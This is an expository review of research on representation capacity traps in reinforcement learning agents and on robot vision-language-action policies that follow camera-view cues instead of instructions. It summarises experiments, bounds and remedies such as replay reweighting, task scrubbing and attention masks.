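Shi and colleagues do not divide this loss into recognition and decision regret, but we can interpret the example that way. If we treat the encoder and its tied readout as fixed, the agent chooses only between S and E. The best available choice earns 0 and the optimum is 0.5, so recognition regret is 0.5 and decision regret is 0. Both values are for the environment where the agent trained.

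The usual definition would also allow a new readout, but this does not change the result if the three values are independent and have the same normal distribution. When features 1 and 2 occur together, the encoder passes on only their sum, and the best estimate of each is half of it. Using these estimates reduces the expected error for the pair from 2 to 1 and raises the return from E to 0, which is level with S and the highest return any head on this encoder can achieve.

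Experiments with frozen encoders gave results close to this calculation. With a little noise in the representation, E earned 0.499 less than S when using the tied readout. With a new neural-network readout, trained on equal amounts of data from both branches, E earned 0.010 more than S. E had earned 0.5 more than S when the encoder had three dimensions, so the new readout recovered only about half of what E had lost.

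The loss here comes from limited capacity. Each branch alone fits into two dimensions, but the two together need three for every pair to be at right angles. In the mazes, by contrast, shrinking the encoder caused a loss because the door's colour made its position redundant in training. A small representation is not always harmful, but *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces* (2026) points out that a small bottleneck necessarily limits performance if no low-rank linear function of the learned features approximates the optimal values well.

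### Why the agent stays on the worse branch

To study learning, Shi and colleagues assume that the encoder adapts fully after every small change in the policy. The probability p then rises if E earns more than S and falls if it earns less. They prove that always choosing S and always choosing E are both stable whenever E's base reward exceeds S's by less than 1.

Features 1 and 2 share a line until p reaches about 0.38, and features 2 and 3 share a line once p exceeds about 0.62. With base rewards of 0 and 0.5, the tipping point is at a p of about 0.44. An agent that starts below it ends up always choosing S, and one that starts above it ends up always choosing E.

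The return rises as the agent approaches either outcome. An agent that starts at p = 0.4 earns about −0.20 with its best encoder and improves to 0 as it gives up E, so its reward curve would show no sign of a problem.

Occasional visits to E do not help. Interference between features 1 and 2 reduces the return from E by its full amount, but the fitting loss weights it by only p. If the agent has to choose E 10% of the time, the best encoder is unchanged and E still earns −0.5. Langosco, Krueger and Gleave (2022) showed in *Training Equilibria in Reinforcement Learning* that agents in partially observable environments can settle on suboptimal policies despite full exploration. In that setting, giving the agent memory helps.

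The choice of branch also changes how common each feature is. For example, feature 3 is always present on S but only half the time on E. To rule this out as the cause, Shi and colleagues built a version with four features that are equally common on both branches and proved that the trap remains. They then fitted encoders to data in which either 40% or 60% of the observations came from E, with identical counts for every feature. Starting from p = 0.5, all 16 agents with the 40% encoders moved to 5%, the lowest permitted probability of choosing E, and all 16 with the 60% encoders moved to 95%, the highest. Differences in which features occur together can therefore be enough to determine the outcome.

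### Noise and an independent readout

The tied readout is an artificial restriction, so Shi and colleagues also analysed a linear readout with its own weights. If the noise in the representation has variance σ² above zero, always choosing S remains a trap when E's advantage in base reward is positive but smaller than

1/(1 + σ²)²

When the representation is noisy, the best linear readout scales down its estimates, which also scales down the interference. The limit is about 0.84 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.25 when it is 1, so more noise narrows the range of rewards over which the trap is possible. With the tied readout, the limit is 1 at any noise level, because noise adds the same error to both branches.

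### Replay for neglected actions

Many agents store past experience and reuse it in training, which is called replay. Replay can keep an action's weight in the fitting loss from falling when the agent stops choosing it. Shi and colleagues prove that the best action keeps its lead if its weight w always satisfies

w > (ε_J + ε) / (Δ − ζ)

Here Δ is the best action's lead over the others when each action has an encoder fitted to it alone. ε_J is the largest loss any action suffers from sharing an encoder, when the shared encoder is chosen to minimize that largest loss. The other two terms allow for imperfect fitting (ε) and errors in the estimated returns (ζ), where ζ must be smaller than Δ.

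The proof uses the fact that, apart from fitting error, the weighted average of the losses from sharing is at most ε_J. An action with weight w can therefore lose at most ε_J/w. If this bound is less than the action's lead, the ranking cannot reverse.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-feature example, ε_J is 7/16 and Δ is 0.5, so with perfect fitting and exact returns the condition requires E to have a weight above 0.875. E actually needs only to pass the tipping point, a weight of about 0.44. Even that is demanding, because stored data that are half S and half E would have to make up about 87% of the training data.

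Replay can also keep the return low after the agent has switched. If 90% of the training data come from an equal mixture of S and E, the agent eventually always chooses E but earns only about 0.24. When replay ends, the encoder adapts fully to E and the return rises to 0.5.

A penalty on overlapping directions can also remove the trap, but only if it is strong. At moderate strengths, features 1 and 2 no longer share a line but still interfere enough to keep the agent on S.

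### Tests with neural networks

These proofs assume ideal fitting and specific policy updates. To test more ordinary training, Shi and colleagues used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on a noisy version of the three-feature task. The encoder was a neural network whose output could use either 2 dimensions or all 64, and the readout had its own weights. E's base reward was 0.15 higher. Each row of the table covers 100 random seeds.

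| Dimensions | Initial probability of choosing E | Runs that ended below 50% | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.095 | 96 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0 | −0.12 |
| 64 | 0.095 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0 | −0.03 |

The initial policy determined the outcome only when the representation was too small, as the theory predicts. The networks with two dimensions also developed different patterns of interference depending on where they started. These results are the strongest experimental support for the trap, although they come from a task designed to produce it.

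The effect was much weaker in larger versions with 16, 32 or 64 features. Of the 40 runs that had too few dimensions and started with a low probability of choosing E, only four ended with E earning less than S, and one of those differences was too small to be clear. All four had 16 features and 8 dimensions.

Another version had four stages, where S was an attempt to leave with an immediate reward and E was an attempt to advance towards a larger one. Limited capacity clearly reduced the average return, from 1.67 for agents with 64 dimensions to 0.61 for agents with 2. However, the experiment did not reproduce the theory's two stable outcomes. All 60 of the two-dimensional runs ended with leaving as the more rewarding choice, whether they had started by choosing E 10%, 50% or 90% of the time.

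Shi and colleagues then continued training other two-dimensional agents, which had already practised on balanced data from E. One copy of each agent always started at the first stage, while another spent half of its additional training starting equally often from each of the four stages. The varied starts raised the mean final return from 0.47 to 1.23, or from −0.33 to 1.07 with frozen encoders. They improved the return in all 20 pairs in both comparisons.

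The frozen encoders could evidently support much better behaviour than ordinary training had produced. In that comparison, at least 1.39 of the regret under ordinary starts was decision regret. Access to later stages can therefore help even when the encoder does not change, so the improvement is not evidence that the encoder was at fault. Timing may also matter, since similar interventions late in training failed in a pilot with one seed.

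### Tests on existing benchmarks

In the grid game MiniGrid DoorKey, an agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Shi and colleagues continued training six agents, each once with a trainable encoder and once with a frozen one. They started some episodes just after the agent had picked up the key, unlocked the door or passed through it. This made agents succeed more often from the normal start in 11 of 12 comparisons, including five of the six with frozen encoders. For agents with 16 dimensions and trainable encoders, the average success rate rose from 22.5% to 30.5%.

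More dimensions did not reliably help in this game. With a bonus for varied actions, agents whose representations had 4, 16, 64 and 128 dimensions succeeded in 1.2%, 25.7%, 14.7% and 11.0% of episodes, respectively. These are averages over three seeds, and results differed widely between seeds. If a shortage of dimensions had been the main problem, the largest representations should have done at least as well as the others.

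The researchers tested replay more directly on two simulated tasks from DMControl, one that involves turning an object with a finger and one that involves hopping. They gave more weight to rarely sampled phases of each task, such as moments when the finger touched the object. The table shows average returns over three training seeds for TD-MPC2, which plans with a world model, and SAC, which does not.

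| Task | TD-MPC2, ordinary replay | TD-MPC2, reweighted replay | SAC, ordinary replay | SAC, reweighted replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger-turn-hard | 695 | 781 | 211 | 194 |
| Hopper-hop | 97 | 133 | 22 | 13 |

Reweighting improved TD-MPC2 in all six pairs of task and seed but lowered SAC's average on both tasks. The paper's main results look better for SAC on the finger task because they compare only the best of the three training runs for each method. A weak penalty on overlap also helped TD-MPC2 in all six pairs. But the penalty acted on the encoder's responses to small changes in each input, and those responses need not correspond to the features in the theory.

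The last experiment used DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model from images, in the survival game Crafter. Shi and colleagues divided a quarter of the world model's training weight equally among the tool-making stages the agent had reached, from no tool to iron. The average score during training rose from 7.83 to 8.43. All three seeds improved, but one accounted for about 70% of the total gain. The result supports giving rare experience more weight, but Shi and colleagues caution that it does not establish that superposition explains the improvement.

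## Robot policies that follow the camera view instead of the instruction

In the traps that Shi and colleagues studied, the agent's own choices determined which features occurred together. Most large robot policies learn from recorded demonstrations, so the people who record them determine this instead. If they film each task from a different camera position, a policy can learn to identify the task from the view and ignore the instruction.

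### Learning from demonstrations

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large network that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the spoon on the towel", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers build it on a vision-language model already trained on large collections of images and text. In some VLAs this model produces the movements itself, while in others a second network, called an action expert, computes them from the model's representations. In the second case, we can treat the vision-language model as the encoder and the action expert as the head, although the action expert is itself a deep network.

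Vision-language-action models (VLAs) learn mostly by imitation, which trains them only to reproduce the demonstrated movements. A reinforcement learning agent that relies on the wrong cue loses reward if its own actions lead to a state where the cue fails. An imitating policy does not act during training, so it gets no such signal. As in reinforcement learning, though, the action expert cannot recover information that the encoder has dropped.

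*APT* (2026) derives a limit on how much a policy loses in training by ignoring its instruction. With a for the action, v for the images and ℓ for the instruction:

0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The difference in the middle is how much the lowest possible training loss rises when the policy uses only the images. If each view appears in only one task, the right-hand side is zero, and a policy that ignores language can fit the demonstrations perfectly. If there are two equally common tasks and the view points to the wrong one in 1% of demonstrations, the right-hand side is still only about 0.08 bits. The paper argues that training favours the policy without language because it is simpler, but the bound shows only that ignoring language raises the lowest possible loss very little.

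### Crossing the cue and the instruction

*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with four variables. T is the task the instruction specifies, U is the visual information needed to carry it out, Z is an irrelevant visual cue, and A is the action. In training, Z carries information about T, so I(T; Z) > 0. The intended policy is π(A | U, T), but a policy π(A | U, Z) can fit the same data.

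To tell the two apart, the test combines each instruction with the other task's cue:

| | Cue A | Cue B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction A | Training | Crossed test |
| Instruction B | Crossed test | Training |

The shortcut rate is the percentage of crossed tests in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. It distinguishes robots that attempt the wrong task from those that attempt the right task but perform it badly.

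Gerigk and colleagues used two bowl-picking tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and filmed each from its own viewpoint. In crossed tests, which paired one task's instruction with the other's viewpoint, they counted a trial as a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer the wrong bowl location. With the largest difference between viewpoints, the shortcut rate was 99% for the vision-language-action model π0 and 100% for π0.5. A smaller model, SmolVLA, took no shortcuts but completed only 10% of the crossed tests, so it struggled to act from an unfamiliar view.

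All the models learned from the same demonstrations, so the data alone do not determine whether a policy relies on the cue. Replacing the vision-language model inside SmolVLA generally made the results worse. One replacement, Qwen2.5-VL, had the best general benchmark scores of the models tested but still produced a high shortcut rate.

### Scrubbing the cue

To fix this, Gerigk and colleagues propose task scrubbing, which adds a classifier that predicts the task from the image features alone. Training changes the visual part of the network to make the classifier fail, as in the methods that align two domains. The table shows averages over three training runs, without and then with scrubbing. SmolVLA-V1 uses an older vision-language model, and SmolVLA-VLM starts with an untrained action expert.

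| Model | Shortcut rate | Success in crossed tests | Success with training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0%, 0% | 10%, 73% | 62%, 74% |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45%, 0% | 4%, 64% | 37%, 66% |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17%, 0% | 4%, 64% | 34%, 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100%, 0% | 0%, 26% | 50%, 44% |
| π0 | 99%, 0% | 0%, 48% | 70%, 69% |
| π0.5 | 100%, 28% | 0%, 28% | 66%, 45% |

Scrubbing worked in two of the π0.5 runs behind the average, but in a third the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. The researchers also chose the scrubbing strength for each model using crossed tests, and have no reliable way to choose it without them.

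In a real-robot experiment, a cup's colour and a towel in the background indicated whether the cup should go left or right. Scrubbing cut SmolVLA-V1's shortcut rate from 100% to 0% and raised its success in 40 crossed trials from 0% to 100%. However, the experiment compared only one trained policy of each kind.

The classifier's accuracy fell to chance during training, but scrubbing had not erased the cue, since new linear classifiers trained afterwards could still identify the task from the image features. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that the features kept changing, which made the instruction the more stable signal.

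The experiments suggest that the cue had overridden the instruction in the original policies. Blocking the connections from the images to the action expert generally moved the expert's representation away from the task that matched the cue. In SmolVLA, the instruction corrected the cue's influence in later layers, but in policies prone to shortcuts this correction was weak or reversed. However, nobody trained new action experts on the frozen encoders, so the experiments cannot establish whether π0's representation still supported the instructed task.

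A scrubbing classifier can use anything in the image that differs between tasks, including the positions of the objects, so complete scrubbing could remove critical features along with the cue. In a second simulator, where the background colour was the cue, scrubbing lowered π0.5's success with the training pairs from 97% to 57%. The policy may have lost visual detail it needed, or the constantly changing features may have been harder to learn from.

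### Fragmented datasets

Real datasets create such cues by accident. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many separate projects. Each sub-dataset has little variety and barely overlaps with the others in appearance. When the researchers told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from another.

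They model this with two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks u and no views v. Within each one, tasks and views are independent. The normalised mutual information is then

2 I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within the two sub-datasets. With one task and one view in each, C is 0 and the result is 1. With five equally common tasks and five equally common views in each, C is 9.29 and the result falls to 0.30.

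The unnormalised information I(u; v) is 1 bit in both cases, because the view still identifies which sub-dataset an image comes from. Variety helps because the view no longer determines which of the five tasks to perform. I(u; v) falls below 1 bit only if the sub-datasets share tasks or views.

In LIBERO experiments, more variety within each sub-dataset and smaller differences between sub-datasets generally reduced shortcuts. But when Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving each task its own viewpoint, MiniVLA's success in crossed tests fell to zero.

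Human judges scored how much the robot performed the task associated with the view, from 0 to 1, and this score, called the shortcut degree, was used to measure reliance on the cue. π0 was then fine-tuned on a real robot with two objects, each filmed from a different viewpoint.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success in crossed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects, one view each | 0.6 | 20% |
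| With a third object, filmed from both views | 0 | 75% |
| With synthetic images of each object from the other view | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object is the more surprising remedy, because its demonstrations contain neither of the combinations in the crossed tests. Showing one object from both sides was enough to make the camera view a poor predictor of the task. These comparisons involve retraining the policy, so they do not show whether the original representation had lost the instruction.

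### Ten tasks with swapped views

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a larger version of the LIBERO test. In training, policies saw five tasks only from the left, at camera angles of 10° to 25°, and five others only from the right, at 55° to 70°. The test showed each group from the other side. Here the shortcut degree is how often the policy performs a task from the group it saw from that side in training.

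The paper's method, DILL, first trains two video encoders. The task encoder learns to give the same output when a program changes a clip's viewpoint, background, lighting or image quality, while the domain encoder learns to recognise those changes. The policy then learns to predict the task encoder's output for the next few frames. Training also penalises overlap between the policy's representation of the present and the domain encoder's output.

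| Policy | Success with training pairs | Success from a new middle view | Success with swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 68% | 22% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Imitation with extra altered images | 82% | 10% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Prediction of ordinary video features | 76% | 24% | 0% | 0.65 |
| DILL without the penalty | 60% | 44% | 44% | 0.06 |
| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 62% | 0.03 |
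| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 0.05 |

Extra images alone barely helped when the views were swapped, and predicting the future did not help when the predicted features could include the view. In a real-robot test, the camera view in training indicated whether the target was red or blue. With the views swapped, ordinary imitation succeeded 29.7% of the time and had a shortcut degree of 47.2%, while DILL succeeded 80.2% of the time and had a shortcut degree of zero. A variant that used the task encoder's output for the present instead of the future did about as well, with a success rate of 83.3% and a shortcut degree of zero.

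Linear classifiers could identify the viewpoint, lighting or image noise from the ordinary policy's final representation 64.4% of the time, compared with 25.4% for DILL and 21.7% by chance. DILL therefore removed much of the cue, at least in a form a linear classifier can use, whereas scrubbing left it readable. This test covered only the cue, so it does not show whether the ordinary policy had also lost the instruction.

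A policy that ignores the view can still follow instructions poorly. On a benchmark that alters LIBERO in various ways, DILL's success fell from 81.6% to 2.9% when the instructions were changed, while OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, still succeeded 70.5% of the time. Kim and colleagues give no figure for ordinary imitation in this test, so we can't tell whether training for invariance caused the weakness.

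### Traces of the camera in pretrained encoders

A vision encoder's features can contain information about the camera before any robot training begins. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of widely used vision encoders, including CLIP and SigLIP. The classifiers identified properties such as camera make, aperture and JPEG compression settings better than chance. These properties relate to the equipment and the image file, not the viewpoint.

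The researchers attribute the traces to correlations in the training data. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test this explanation, they recompressed the ImageNet photographs so that each class tended to have its own JPEG settings. The stronger the link between class and settings, the more accurately the features revealed those settings. The features also revealed more about resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to the classes. When the link between class and JPEG settings was strong, the networks became worse at recognising the original photographs.

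Some of the accuracy may have been lost because information was present but hard to use. Stojnić and colleagues added a linear layer to frozen encoders and trained it to hide the JPEG settings. Even for a network trained with a perfect link between class and settings, this made two example classes easier to separate in a plot of the features. A linear layer cannot add information, so the encoder's features must already have contained information that distinguished the classes.

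The study includes no robots. Separate robot projects often use different cameras, so these traces could help a policy recognise which sub-dataset an image resembles, but this is untested.

### Masks and what they could remove

Designers can also mark the parts of an image that matter. In *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on human-annotated images to predict a mask that covers the relevant objects and the robot. During fine-tuning, a penalty pushes the policy's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) towards the mask. The finished policy receives the whole image and no longer needs the mask.

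Eight simulated tasks each had three to five unrelated objects on the table. Four models had average success rates of 27% to 53% without the penalty and 50% to 79% with it. In five tasks on a real robot, π0.5's average success with distractions rose from 27% to 53%.

Most of these distractions were new objects rather than cues that had predicted the task in training, so the tests mainly measure robustness to irrelevant features. The penalty also greatly increased the overlap between attention and human-drawn masks, but it trains the policy to produce that overlap. Attention does not reliably show what controls a policy. When Gerigk and colleagues directly penalised attention to images, language became the dominant influence by their measure in every model, yet π0 still had a shortcut rate of 68%. Fine-tuning with masks changes the whole policy, so the improvement could come from the encoder,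 the action expert or both.

A mask can hide something critical. In one of the real tasks, the robot has to put a folded garment into a cabinet, and Sun and colleagues treat the right-hand door as a distraction because it is open only in the test. If the arm could hit that door, the door's position would matter, and masking it would make the representation under-specific, as filtering out the real door did in the mazes.

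Their method is safer than blanking because the door remains in the image. When the penalty conflicts with imitation, training also removes the conflicting part of the penalty. This protects features that help predict the demonstrated movements, which would not include a door that was closed in every demonstration. The researchers warn that masks may fail when it is unclear what is relevant, when objects are largely hidden, or when scenes differ from the annotated images.

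### Finding the object but reaching elsewhere

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether information is missing or overridden. The researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another object in LIBERO scenes, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six VLAs almost always went to the requested object's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

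In the next test, the scenes stayed the same but the instruction named a different object. SmolVLA and two other models still went to the position from the scene's original task. SmolVLA had not followed the viewpoint in the crossed tests, so a model that resists one misleading cue may still follow another. The π models mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. For them, the instruction had become the misleading cue, and they failed to act on the critical feature, the object's current position.

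To find out whether π0.5 had lost that position, Zhang and colleagues blocked two routes from the instruction to the action expert. One passes through the image features, where the object's name can be matched with its location, and the other is direct. By a stricter count, the unmodified policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The network had located the object at least some of the time, but the direct route often overrode that information. With every object in its usual place, the policy still reached successfully 199 times out of 200 when the direct route was blocked, so ordinary tests would not have exposed the conflict.

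Neither block made π0 reach the moved object. Its attention to the object was also weak, which suggests that its representation lacked the object's position. This evidence is not conclusive, because a newly trained action expert might still have extracted the position.

The researchers then strengthened the route through the image and removed the direct route's influence while π0.5 was running. Success with swapped objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success in the original scenes fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. They changed none of the network's weights, so the policy already had the information behind this gain. Similarly, a new head can succeed on a frozen encoder only if the encoder has kept the information it needs.

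The gain varied between objects. For the milk, successful reaches rose from 0 to 46 out of 50. For the barbecue sauce, neither correction helped, and the network's attention barely favored the right object. The policy may therefore have kept the milk's position without using it, but lost the position of the barbecue sauce.
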